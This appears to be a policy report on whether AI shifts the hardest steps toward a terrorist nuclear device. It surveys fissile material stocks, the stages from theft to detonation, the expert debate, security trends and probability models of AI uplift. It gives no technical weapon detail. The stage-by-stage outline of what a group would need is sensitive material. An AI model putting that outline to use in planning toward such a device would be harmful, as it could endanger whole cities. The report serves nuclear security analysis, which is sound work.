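# Whether AI changes the bottlenecks on a terrorist nuclear device

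## What would a terrorist group have to do to set off a nuclear device?

An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive that a non-state group builds. Like a military warhead, it gets its energy from a chain reaction in uranium or plutonium, but its builders have no state laboratory or test site. No terrorist group is known to have acquired one, but at least two have tried. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology. Al-Qaeda reportedly sought to buy weapons and material, and it tried to recruit insiders and design its own weapon. Both failed, according to *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), a chapter in a study of nuclear terrorism by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government.

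Those failures do not show that the task is impossible. Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, concluded that a capable and well-organised group might be able to make at least a crude bomb without a state's help, though this would be among the most difficult kinds of attack to carry out. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2011), a study by American and Russian researchers, likewise found it plausible that a technically sophisticated group could make, deliver and detonate such a bomb. Both judgements apply only to a group that already has enough of the right material.

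AI developers and nuclear security specialists now ask whether AI makes any part of setting off a nuclear device easier. Answering that question requires knowing what a group would have to do.

### Four kinds of nuclear terrorism

"Nuclear terrorism" covers acts that have little in common technically. The National Academies' chapter *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) distinguishes four: using a weapon from a state's arsenal, using an improvised nuclear device, deliberately spreading radioactivity, and attacking a nuclear facility.

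A weapon built by a state would be the most destructive option. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that nine states hold about 12,187 warheads. A warhead is reliable and transportable, and it can explode with the force of hundreds of thousands of tonnes of TNT. But all American warheads have use controls, built-in safeguards against unauthorised detonation. Little is public about how well other countries' equivalents work. A state might give a weapon to a group it sponsors, but investigators could probably trace the weapon afterwards, which the National Academies consider an important deterrent.

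A "dirty bomb" uses explosives or other means to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. It might kill some people and close several city blocks for a long clean-up. The materials are easier to get because hospitals and industry use them every day. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small package of explosive and radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. He meant it as a demonstration, and nobody set it off.

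Sabotaging a reactor does not require a bomb either. In 2014, an unidentified insider forced a Belgian power reactor to shut down, which cost the operator a great deal but released no radioactivity.

An improvised nuclear device would be less reliable than a state weapon, with a smaller and less predictable explosion and a higher risk of going off by accident. In a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. It is much harder to make than a dirty bomb, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. Improvised devices and stolen warheads can overlap, because thieves who could not defeat a warhead's use controls might still take out the material inside. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* lists three ways terrorists could get a weapon: a state could transfer one, someone could steal a weapon or its material, or the group could build a device from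 material it had obtained illegally. To make an improvised device, a group would have to steal or buy the material and then build the weapon.

### What fissile material is and who holds it

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. When a neutron strikes one of its atoms, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The two fissile materials that matter here are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Many other substances are dangerously radioactive but cannot be used to make a nuclear explosive. One example is cobalt-60, a radiation source used in medicine and industry, which the Islamic State gained access to when it overran Mosul.

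Fissile material does not occur in nature in usable form. Uranium is abundant in the Earth's crust, but only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the fissile kind (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*). Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. The two are nearly identical chemically, so raising the share of uranium-235 takes a demanding and expensive industrial process called enrichment. By international convention, uranium is highly enriched when that share is 20 percent or more. Plutonium barely exists in nature. Producing it takes a nuclear reactor and a plant that separates it from the radioactive used fuel. The Tobin Project's *Make America Safe* judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists could produce either material in the foreseeable future. If that is right, a group would have to obtain material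 from a state's stockpile or material that has already leaked from one.

At the beginning of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. In Kristensen and Korda's country figures, Russia and the United States hold about 93 percent of the highly enriched uranium. Most of that is in weapons or available for weapons use.

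Plutonium is more widely spread and mostly civilian. Russia has about 193 tonnes, the United Kingdom 120, France 105 and the United States 88. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that ranks countries on nuclear security, counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material.

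These totals are estimates, and some are imprecise. The estimate for Russia's military uranium has a margin of error of plus or minus 120 tonnes, about thirty times the roughly 4 tonnes held by all states without nuclear weapons combined. Only about 8 tonnes of the uranium is under international safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that checks whether a state is diverting material to weapons. Each state is responsible for preventing theft through its own guards, locks and record-keeping.

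Governments are also doing little to shrink the stocks. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and that October Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement. India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material, according to IPFM.

### The stages from material to detonation

A pathway is the sequence of stages from obtaining the material to detonation. According to the National Academies, a group would need money, help from insiders, trained experts, a sanctuary with a technical facility, enough time, covert transport, a means of delivery, and the discipline to hide the effort from the authorities. These needs fall into five stages.

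1. Material. The group must get highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium out of a state's control, by theft, by purchase or through an insider, meaning a person with authorised access to a nuclear site, its material or its information who helps an attacker. This takes money and long preparation, and secrecy afterwards as well as before, because a state that notices a loss will start looking.
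2. Design. A few people with training in physics and engineering must settle on a device that would work with the material the group has or expects to have. The work is cheap and easy to hide compared with the other stages, but it takes time and people able to tell a sound idea from a bad one.
3. Fabrication. Metallurgists, chemists and engineers must turn the material into a working device. They need equipment and a safe place to work for as long as the job lasts, and each purchase and each new colleague is a possible leak.
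4. Transport. A small team must move the material, the equipment and eventually the device without attracting notice. The cost may be modest, but this is where the group comes closest to police, border guards and radiation detectors.
5. Delivery. Someone must bring the device to the target and set it off. Few people and little money are necessary by then, but the secret has to hold to the last hour and the device has to work the first time.

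A group doesn't have to follow these stages in the order listed. Al-Qaeda's design effort got as far as explosive tests in Afghanistan, though the group had no fissile material. A group might also move its material before it builds anything. But it must complete all five stages to set off a device.

Any state that can produce the material and knows how to build a device could give a terrorist group material, components or know-how. The National Academies expect such help to raise a group's chances substantially. AI would add less for a group with that backing than for one starting with nothing.

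### Frontier models, agents and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known are the large language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, points out that new models enter this category and old ones drop out as the field progresses. A test result for last year's frontier model is therefore weak evidence about this year's.

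An agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer, while an agent given a goal can search, read, run programs, write messages and try again when a step fails. An agent can therefore save a small group labour as well as supply it with knowledge. Both systems work with text, images, code and data, so a physical task still needs a person or a machine to carry it out.

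Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with AI over what the same actor could do with other available tools. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a group gets some planning task right three times in ten with a search engine and a good library, and four times in ten with an AI model. The uplift is one more success in every ten attempts. A demonstration of the model on its own would show only the four in ten, which would make the model look far more dangerous than it is.

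This matters more in the nuclear field than in most, because so much was public before AI arrived. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1977 that a small group could possibly design a crude device if someone provided the material. The National Academies find plenty of open information on the subject today, although its accuracy is often suspect. A model that only repeats this information gives no uplift over a library. It might give some if it could tell which information is accurate, but it might set the group back if it added errors and stated them confidently. Lackner and Kara report doubt among the experts they consulted on attacks against nuclear sites about how much of AI's help is new, since computers could sift large amounts of data well before the latest models.

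A hired expert is a harder comparison for AI than a search engine or a library, because an expert can look at a plan, see what is wrong with it and say what to do next. But experts cost money, may refuse, and may go to the police. Aum Shinrikyo had money and still failed to hire the Russian scientists it wanted. A model no better than a mediocre consultant could therefore help a group a good deal if it cannot recruit one, but could add almost nothing if the group already has a physicist. Any figure for uplift needs to specify the actor and the alternative to which the model is being compared.

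### Information, access and skill

Specialists who worry about AI focus on different stages. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that AI could speed up learning how to build a device. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues were concerned that AI could make it easier to get the nuclear material, especially through secret enrichment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts. Its summary of them, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), concentrates on theft and sabotage at nuclear sites and describes AI as something that could accelerate existing threats. Because these concerns are about different stages, one could be right while the others are wrong.

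One way to compare the stages is to ask what would remain to be done at each if the group had a perfect written answer to every question it could think of. If little would remain, the stage mainly requires information, which a good enough AI model could in principle supply. If the group would still have to get past guards to reach what it needs, the obstacle is physical access. If the group would have the right instructions but be unable to carry them out, it lacks skill, in particular tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that comes from practice and supervision and that written instructions do not fully convey.

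Almost every stage requires some mix of information, physical access and skill. Thieves need access, but they also need to know what is where, and an insider can provide both. Fabrication requires a design on paper and people to handle the metal. Even design, which looks like pure information, may depend on judgement that specialists acquire only by working alongside other specialists. How much AI could change therefore depends on which of the three each stage mainly requires.

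## Why do analysts say that getting the material is the hardest step?

Analysts disagree about how likely nuclear terrorism is, but nearly all of them treat the material as the biggest obstacle. A group that cannot make its own highly enriched uranium or plutonium has to get it from a state's stocks. The physics and engineering barriers to production change slowly, but protection against theft depends on guards, locks and record-keeping, which governments can let weaken.

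### The case for material as the bottleneck

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the stage that most limits the chance of success, so help with other stages achieves little until it is overcome. Bunn and Wier based their case that getting the material is the hardest step on the physics of fission, the properties of the materials and the principles of weapon design. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are so difficult to make that no plausible terrorist group could do it (testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca). Making the material took more than 90 percent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs. A group that stole finished material would skip most of that work.

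A government wants weapons that are safe to store, efficient and predictable, while a terrorist group might accept one that is none of these. According to Bunn, repeated government studies in the United States and several other countries have found it plausible that a group could make such a crude weapon. The group would still have to be well organised and sustain a long project, with some knowledge of physics, considerable knowledge of explosives and some ability to machine the material.

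Bunn and Wier wrote that if a highly capable group had enough material, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that the group could not use it. Governments therefore cannot safely assume that such a group would fail, though it might still fail more often than not.

Some weapon designers have gone further. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison 2009) collects several of their statements. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in 1973 that anyone with the essential materials could make a bomb from information in the open literature. Theodore Taylor, who designed the smallest and largest American fission bombs of his day, called the task "very easy" once the material was there. Taylor and four other former weapon designers, led by Carson Mark, were more guarded in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), concluding that a group could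 build a crude device if it met a number of demanding requirements.

Allison, a Harvard political scientist who served as an assistant secretary of defense, also cites evidence from government. As a senator, Joe Biden asked the three American weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude device if they had the nuclear material. They said yes, and then built one from commercially available components without breaking any US law. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence reported that American agencies believed al-Qaeda could have made at least a crude device if it had obtained fissile material. The CIA had earlier judged that stolen or purchased material would cut the time Iraq needed for a bomb from years to months.

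The Manhattan Project's budget shows clearly that material takes most of the effort. The evidence that the remaining work is easy is weaker, because the people who say so had mostly spent their careers doing it. The laboratories' demonstration showed that the components were on sale and legal to buy, but not that people without a weapons laboratory's experience could choose the right ones and make them work together. Iraq, too, had a state programme with its own scientists and workshops. A fairer test would use people who had never worked on weapons, as the US government's Nth Country Experiment did in the 1960s for design alone.

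### The case that every stage is hard

*Nuclear Terrorism Redux* (2010), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, divides the debate into two camps. "Conventionalists" think an attack will happen eventually. "Skeptics" think that the nuclear world is more secure than ever and that others have overstated the danger. Allison is a conventionalist, and the political scientist John Mueller is the best-known skeptic. Michael Levi, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations when he published *On Nuclear Terrorism* in 2007, fits neither camp well.

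Levi starts from the premise that a terrorist group must complete every stage of a plot, so a defence needs to succeed at only one. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of the book, describes Levi's argument that several layers of defence, such as border checks and police informers, can together give a plot a poor chance even if each is fairly weak, because whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well do so. Levi calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism". The layers may also discourage a group from trying. Many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, appear to be cautious about tactics, with members who will risk their lives but not for an operation they expect to fail.

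Potter reports that most experts accept the US National Research Council's judgement that a group could make a crude uranium weapon without a state's help. They agree much less about how much skill and how many people the group would need. Some think very little skill would do, while some senior Russian nuclear officials deny that any non-state group could manage it, even with enough material. Levi's position is between these. He accepts that it is possible but finds the work far more demanding than several other writers of the time did. The physicist Peter Zimmerman and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis had described a small team building a bomb on a farm. According to Potter, Levi objected that people with the right experience and suitable tools would not be easy to find.

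Even so, Levi calls state stockpiles the "gateways to nuclear terrorism", and his first recommendation is to secure weapons and material where they are. He thinks this would also make the later layers of defence work better.

Mueller is more pessimistic about the terrorists' prospects. His essay *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, describes the plot as a long sequence of obstacles. Armed theft would bring immediate pursuit. Bribing insiders would mean trusting people who might cheat the group, inform on it or supply worthless material. The builders would need a well-equipped workshop and a team of specialists willing to leave their ordinary lives for months without making friends, family or police suspicious. Mueller multiplies the assumed odds of overcoming each obstacle and concludes that the chance of overcoming them all is extremely small,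 though this calculation is much disputed.

Some weapons experts also agree with him. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, wrote that a subnational group could hardly accomplish the task. In their view, general ideas and sketches are not enough, and even a group with good plans would have to redesign the device. Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, considered it "farfetched at best" that a group could do the work in isolation, with unreliable electricity and few tools. Taylor and Younger both had experience of weapons work but reached opposite conclusions, so such experience doesn't settle the question.

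Younger and Bunn may disagree partly because they picture different groups. Younger describes an isolated group with poor facilities, while Bunn describes one that is organised, patient and technically competent. A group could fail in the conditions Younger describes but succeed in those Bunn describes.

Allison's main reply to the sceptics is that they confuse making the material with making the bomb. A state's nuclear programme costs billions largely because the state has to produce its own material, so its cost is a poor guide to what a group with stolen material would face. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the size of state programmes, but a weaker one to Younger and the Swiss physicists, whose doubts are about the work that remains once the group has its material.

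The history of terrorism hasn't settled whether getting the material is the hardest step. Taylor warned in the early 1970s that within ten or fifteen years it would be too late to prevent a few bombs. In 2004 Allison judged a successful nuclear attack on a major city within a decade more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. No attack happened, which counts somewhat against the highest estimates, though an event with even odds fails to happen half the time, and governments did much more in those years to secure material. The lack of attacks tells us almost nothing about how hard it is to fabricate a device, because no group is known to have obtained enough material to try.

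Al-Qaeda's record is also open to both readings, because the group never had material to give to anyone who might have helped it build a bomb. In August 2001 its leaders met two Pakistani nuclear scientists. Mueller says the discussion was rudimentary and the two men probably could not have helped, since they knew about processing material but not about bomb design. Allison points out that the board of the charity the two men had founded also included a scientist who did know about weapon construction and an industrialist who owned Pakistan's largest foundry.

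The National Academies agree with the conventionalists that getting the material is the hardest stage. In their 2024 study, they call the acquisition of enough fissile material, not expertise, "the most significant barrier" to an improvised device. But in the same chapter they describe construction as challenging even with the material in hand. In the following chapter, they explain that they consider nuclear terrorism improbable because of both the programmes that secure weapons and material and the difficulty of fabricating a device.

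### Why the remaining difficulty matters for AI

In a debate, Levi and Allison both said that the exact probability of an attack mattered little, because even a small chance of a catastrophe deserves attention. Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, a post about the debate, asked what they were then arguing about. Both wanted nuclear material secured, so they had little to argue about on that question, but the difference between them is important for judging AI.

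Suppose that a group has one chance in a thousand of obtaining enough material. All the numbers in this example are invented. If Taylor is roughly right, and a group with material would succeed eight times in ten, its overall chance is 8 in 10,000. An AI system that made every step after the theft certain to work would raise that to 10 in 10,000, an increase of a quarter. If Younger is roughly right, and a group with material would succeed only once in a hundred attempts, its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. The same AI system would raise that to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase.

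Whether fabrication is easy or hard, a group's chance of building a device can't exceed its chance of getting the material, however much help it has with the later stages. Within that limit, AI could make more of a difference if the sceptics are right that fabrication is hard, since a group with material would hardly need help with easy stages. People who are reassured by the difficulty of those stages therefore have more reason to worry about AI help, and to ask whether the stages will stay hard, than people who already think they are easy.

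How much of that room AI could use depends on the kind of difficulty. Some of the obstacles the sceptics describe, such as having to redesign when a plan doesn't fit, come partly from a lack of information. Others depend on practical skill, equipment, electricity and loyal colleagues, and advice from a computer helps less with those. If most of the difficulty is of the second kind, AI would bring a group only slightly nearer the ceiling.

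The illustration also assumes that the chance of obtaining material stays fixed. If AI or anything else doubled that chance, the overall chance would double too, whichever camp is right about the other steps. Nuclear security therefore matters to both camps.

### How strong the material barrier is now

IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* reports that about 1,100 tonnes of the world's highly enriched uranium is in weapons or available for them, compared with only about 140 tonnes of plutonium. The other 425 tonnes or so of plutonium is civilian, not directly suitable for weapons, or covered by owners' promises not to use it in weapons, which do not prevent theft.

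Bunn told the US Senate in 2008 that the loss of a tiny fraction of one percent of the world's stocks of nuclear material could cause a global catastrophe. Records are not precise enough to rule out such a loss. Levi contrasted nuclear material with the gold in the US bullion depository at Fort Knox, whose managers know how much they have and hardly ever move it. There is no equally reliable figure for the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and significant quantities travel between sites. When Levi wrote, some countries had never carried out a physical inventory.

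Allison cites Bunn's finding that nearly all the stolen uranium and plutonium seized by authorities had never been reported missing. Mueller replies that the known thefts of highly enriched uranium over the preceding ten years totaled far less than a bomb would require. Both can be true, but Mueller's point is less reassuring because it covers only known thefts, and Bunn's finding suggests that owners don't reliably notice their losses.

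Governments have made the barrier much stronger since the 1990s. Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, the United States and Russia diluted 500 tonnes of Russian highly enriched uranium into ordinary reactor fuel, an amount equal to more than a third of the highly enriched uranium that exists today. American experts helped former Soviet sites improve their locks, guards and material accounting. Governments also converted research reactors, which are small reactors used for science and for making medical isotopes, to run on uranium enriched to below 20 percent, and shipped the old fuel back to the countries that had supplied it. This work was far from complete in 2009, when Allison counted 130 research reactors in 40 developing and transitional countries that still held weapons-usable material.

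Removing all the material from a country is the most permanent protection, because nothing remains there to steal. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of it fell from 32 in 2012, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative first published its index, to 22 in the 2020 edition (NTI, 2021). Much of that progress came during the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders between 2010 and 2016. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), published ten years after the last summit, the summits and related programmes achieved enormous progress, but the risk persists.

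Since then the removals have stalled. NTI still counts 22 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material. France is one of them, and IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists its civilian highly enriched uranium at 5,363 kilograms at the end of 2024, 6 kilograms less than a year earlier. Russia's civilian plutonium rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes over the same year.

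Security conditions have also worsened. In the 2023 edition of the index, the median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, its first fall since the index began. NTI reported that eight of them had increased their stocks in three years and that risk environments had deteriorated in 12, largely because of political instability. In August 2025 Roecker wrote that attention to nuclear security was at its lowest point in decades. Heads of state had dealt with the subject at the summits, but it had since gone back to the lower levels of government departments.

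The 2026 edition, published in September, describes a "dramatic deterioration" in the two countries with the largest stocks, Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 percent of all weapons-usable material (NTI 2026). Both have suspended international cooperation. Russia is also producing more material, and the US score fell further than any country's ever has between editions. NTI attributes most of that fall to the declining independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants.

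Separated plutonium is accumulating fastest in countries that reprocess spent reactor fuel by dissolving it and extracting the plutonium. Stocks of highly enriched uranium are rising in several countries, but the world total is slowly shrinking, which is somewhat reassuring because most analysts expect a terrorist group to prefer uranium. NTI also found that twelve countries are still improving their own security and helping others improve theirs.

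Security requirements at individual sites are uneven. In a companion article, NTI (2026) covers the 50 countries and areas that have weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities. Only 26 of them require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments. Thirty-three hold joint exercises between a site's guards and the outside forces that would reinforce them, but only 21 do so every year.

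None of this shows that thefts have increased. NTI works from public information about laws, regulations, institutions and political conditions, and does not test whether guards at a particular site would stop an intruder. The largest item in the American decline is less alarming for theft than it sounds, because most of the American material belongs to the weapons programme, where the Department of Energy oversees security, not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The end of cooperation between Russia and the United States is more worrying, because outsiders now know less about conditions at Russian sites than they did twenty years ago. Nuclear material is probably still far better protected than it was in the 1990s, but governments have stopped strengthening that protection and in some places are letting it weaken.

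### Data centres, new reactors and new fuels

AI could affect how hard it is to get the material even if it gives terrorists no help. The data centres that train and run AI models use a lot of electricity, and technology companies have turned to nuclear power for some of it. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, that its owner planned to restart. The next month Google signed an agreement with Kairos Power, an American developer of small reactors, and Amazon invested in another, X-energy.

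AI is one of several causes of the nuclear revival. Roecker, describing a global expansion in 2025, attributed it to countries' targets for cutting carbon emissions and did not mention data centres. More than two dozen countries without a nuclear power plant are exploring the technology, and many of them have no large AI industry. The plutonium that most concerns NTI comes from reprocessing, which several countries began decades before the current demand for AI. However, the data centre agreements give some new reactor designs customers and money that might otherwise have taken years to secure.

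Whether an additional reactor makes theft easier depends mainly on its fuel. The Three Mile Island reactor uses ordinary fuel, in which about 5 percent or less of the uranium is uranium-235. A thief could not make a nuclear explosive from it. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive material, and a group would need an industrial plant to separate it. A hundred more reactors of this kind would give guards and inspectors more work, but they would add almost no weapons-usable material that could be stolen unless their owners reprocessed the fuel.

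The reactors that Kairos and X-energy are developing use a different fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). It contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, just under the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Roecker says that HALEU will require stronger security than ordinary fuel. He is also concerned about fuel plants, because wider enrichment capacity makes it technically easier to produce weapons-usable uranium. That would chiefly help a state that wanted a bomb. A terrorist group would benefit only if material then leaked from the state.

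Reactor developers respond that HALEU is by definition not highly enriched, so a thief would still face the enrichment problem that keeps terrorists from making their own material. This argument is strong when the thief is a small group. It is a weaker reason for light security, because the 20 percent line is a convention and fuel just below it is much closer to weapons-usable uranium than ordinary fuel is.

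Plutonium fuel is the more serious concern. Roecker notes that some advanced reactor designs would use it, and separated plutonium can be used in a weapon without enrichment. In 2025 the United States ended its programme for burying surplus plutonium and decided to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel. The plutonium would have to leave a guarded government store, pass through a fuel factory and travel to the reactor, and at each point a thief or an insider would have opportunities that do not exist while it stays in the store. Supporters argue that a reactor is a good way to get rid of plutonium, because it consumes some and leaves the rest in highly radioactive spent fuel, but this is true only once the fuel has been in the reactor for a while.

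Most of this has not happened yet. Google and Kairos plan a first reactor by 2030, and companies have not yet built a large-scale supply chain for either fuel. Regulators can still set security requirements before the material starts to move. If AI's demand for electricity does make the material easier to get, it will be because governments approved plutonium fuels or more reprocessing without paying for the protection they need.

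## How could one tell whether AI has moved a bottleneck?

If AI made one stage of the pathway easier, the effect on the likelihood of an attack would depend on how the stages combine. In a multiplicative model, the chance of completing the pathway is the product of the chances at each stage, so every stage matters, whereas in a weakest-link model only the hardest stage does.

### Weakest links and multiplied chances

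Write p₁ for the chance that a group gets the material, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ for its chances at design, fabrication and delivery, with transport counted as part of delivery. The weakest-link model sets the overall chance equal to the smallest of the four:

P = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

The multiplicative model sets it equal to their product, where each p is the chance of completing a stage once the group has completed the earlier ones:

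P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose the chances are 0.02 for material, 0.5 for design, 0.3 for fabrication and 0.5 for delivery (these numbers are invented). The two models then lead to very different conclusions about what AI could do.

| What changes | Weakest-link model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.0015 |
| Design becomes certain | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Design, fabrication and delivery all become certain | 0.02 | 0.02 |
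| The chance of getting material doubles | 0.04 | 0.003 |

In the weakest-link model, help with the later stages doesn't raise the group's chance of success. In the multiplicative model, perfecting the design doubles that chance, and perfecting all three later stages multiplies it by about 13. But it can't exceed 0.02 unless the chance of getting material rises.

The factor of 13 comes from how far each of the other three stages' chances of success could rise before reaching certainty. Design and delivery, both at 0.5, can double, and fabrication, at 0.3, can rise by a factor of 3.3. If all three had started at 0.9, perfecting them would have raised the total by only 37 percent. So even if material is the bottleneck, it follows that AI matters little only if the other stages are already easy.

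The weakest-link model is right in one special case, when a single quality, such as the group's overall competence, decides every stage. Any group able to get past the hardest stage would then get past the others too, so a group's chance of completing every stage would equal its chance of getting past the hardest one. Someone who believes that only a highly capable group could steal the material, and that such a group would have little trouble afterwards, is using this model.

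### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn set out the best-known multiplicative model in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His example assumes two groups with some chance of success, each with a 0.3 chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an expected 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try theft by outsiders, theft with an insider's help, the black market or a willing state. For each route, Bunn multiplies the chance that the group picks it by the chance that it works, then adds the results.

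For theft with an insider's help, both chances are 0.3, and their product is 0.09. Theft by outsiders adds 0.04, the black market 0.06 and a willing state 0.01, so an attempt has a 0.20 chance of obtaining material.

A group that has the material then has a 0.4 chance of making it into a workable device and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.056. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of at least one attack is

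1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

Bunn's formula gives a probability of 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. He called his inputs one plausible set and invited readers to try their own. If AI raised the 0.4 probability to 1 and changed nothing else, the formula would give about 60 percent over ten years.

Bunn ran the model with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs in his lecture slides *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (2020). The last row below applies his formula to a case he did not consider, in which every step after getting the material is certain to work.

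| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts in ten years | 6 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt obtains material | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Chance of building and detonating a device, given material | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Chance of an attack in ten years | 27% | 0.8% |
| Chance of an attack if the later steps always work | 71% | 10% |

The two sets of estimates differ by less than a factor of two on material, the stage analysts discuss most, but by a factor of 3.5 on the later steps and six on the number of attempts. Perfect help with the later steps would multiply the optimist's overall estimate by about 12 and the pessimist's by less than three, though the pessimist's would rise by more percentage points.

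### Mueller's twenty hurdles

John Mueller divides the pathway into many more steps. Kwok, in a student paper at the University of Ottawa, counts twenty steps in Mueller's sequence of obstacles and credits the steps to Levi.

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports Mueller's estimate as one in three billion. A group with a one-in-three chance of clearing each of twenty hurdles has roughly that chance of clearing them all (about one in 3.5 billion). If the chance at each hurdle is one in two, the overall chance rises to about one in a million, and if it is nine in ten, to about one in eight.

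The result therefore depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. It also depends on how many hurdles the analyst chooses to count. Someone who splits fabrication into five hurdles and gives each a one-in-three chance of being cleared puts the chance of fabrication at 1 in 243, without learning anything new about fabrication.

Mueller's chain also leaves more room for AI to raise the odds of success than any other estimate. An AI system that raised the chance of clearing every hurdle from one in three to one in two would make success more than 3,000 times more likely, though still only one in a million. Help that broad is hard to imagine, because many of the hurdles concern people, and an AI system can't make an accomplice loyal. But it could remove a hurdle if it did the work of someone the group would otherwise have to recruit and trust.

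### What the numbers rest on

Downes and Hobbs, security researchers at King's College London, object to all such estimates. They argue that nuclear terrorism has too few past cases for anyone to calculate the risk, as an insurer does for car crashes, and too few similar events for an expert to give a useful judgement. They therefore call it a "virtual risk" and consider any number put on it misleading. For example, Bunn based his black-market inputs largely on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any material.

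The spread of published estimates supports them. They contrast Mueller's figure with Allison's "more likely than not", and treat both as yearly chances. Allison was writing about a decade, which works out to about 7 percent a year, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. Even people who share Allison's concern differ widely. On the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), Jeffrey Lewis discussed a forecast of 20 percent a year, which would make an attack within ten years almost 90 percent likely. He would have put the chance about ten times lower, and he called Bunn's calculation of just over 3 percent plausible.

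Waiting to see whether an attack happens does little to show whose estimate is right. In an article from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018), Allison himself asked whether his 2004 estimate had been wrong. If Bunn's 2006 inputs had held ever since, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been about one in two. On Mueller's figure, it would have been close to certain. The absence of an attack is therefore only about twice as likely on Mueller's figure as on Bunn's inputs, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates so far apart. A change caused by AI over two or three years would be even harder to detect in the record of attacks.

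Another objection is that the stages are not independent. Multiplying is correct if each chance is the chance given success so far, as Bunn's formula requires. But using the average group's chance at every stage gives the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group in ten is highly competent and has a 0.9 chance at each of four stages, while the other nine have no chance at all. The average chance at each stage is 0.09, and multiplying the four averages gives about 1 in 15,000. The true chance for a group picked at random is about 1 in 15, because any group that passes the first stage is a competent one. Mueller's long chain is especially open to this error.

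AI could also link the outcomes of the stages, because a group that relied on the same model throughout might get good advice at every stage or carry an early mistake through the rest.

Terrorists also react to defences. Bunn notes in a set of slides that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, will try to pick out the least protected site. Downes and Hobbs trace the method of multiplying probabilities along a chain of events to engineering, where analysts use it to study reactors whose parts fail at fairly steady rates. The method suits terrorism less well. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians. A model that treats a group's choices as fixed inputs would not capture such a shift.

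Downes and Hobbs still want to keep the models as a way to structure thinking and find out where analysts disagree. Bunn's two sets of inputs are useful for that.

### How many groups try, and how often

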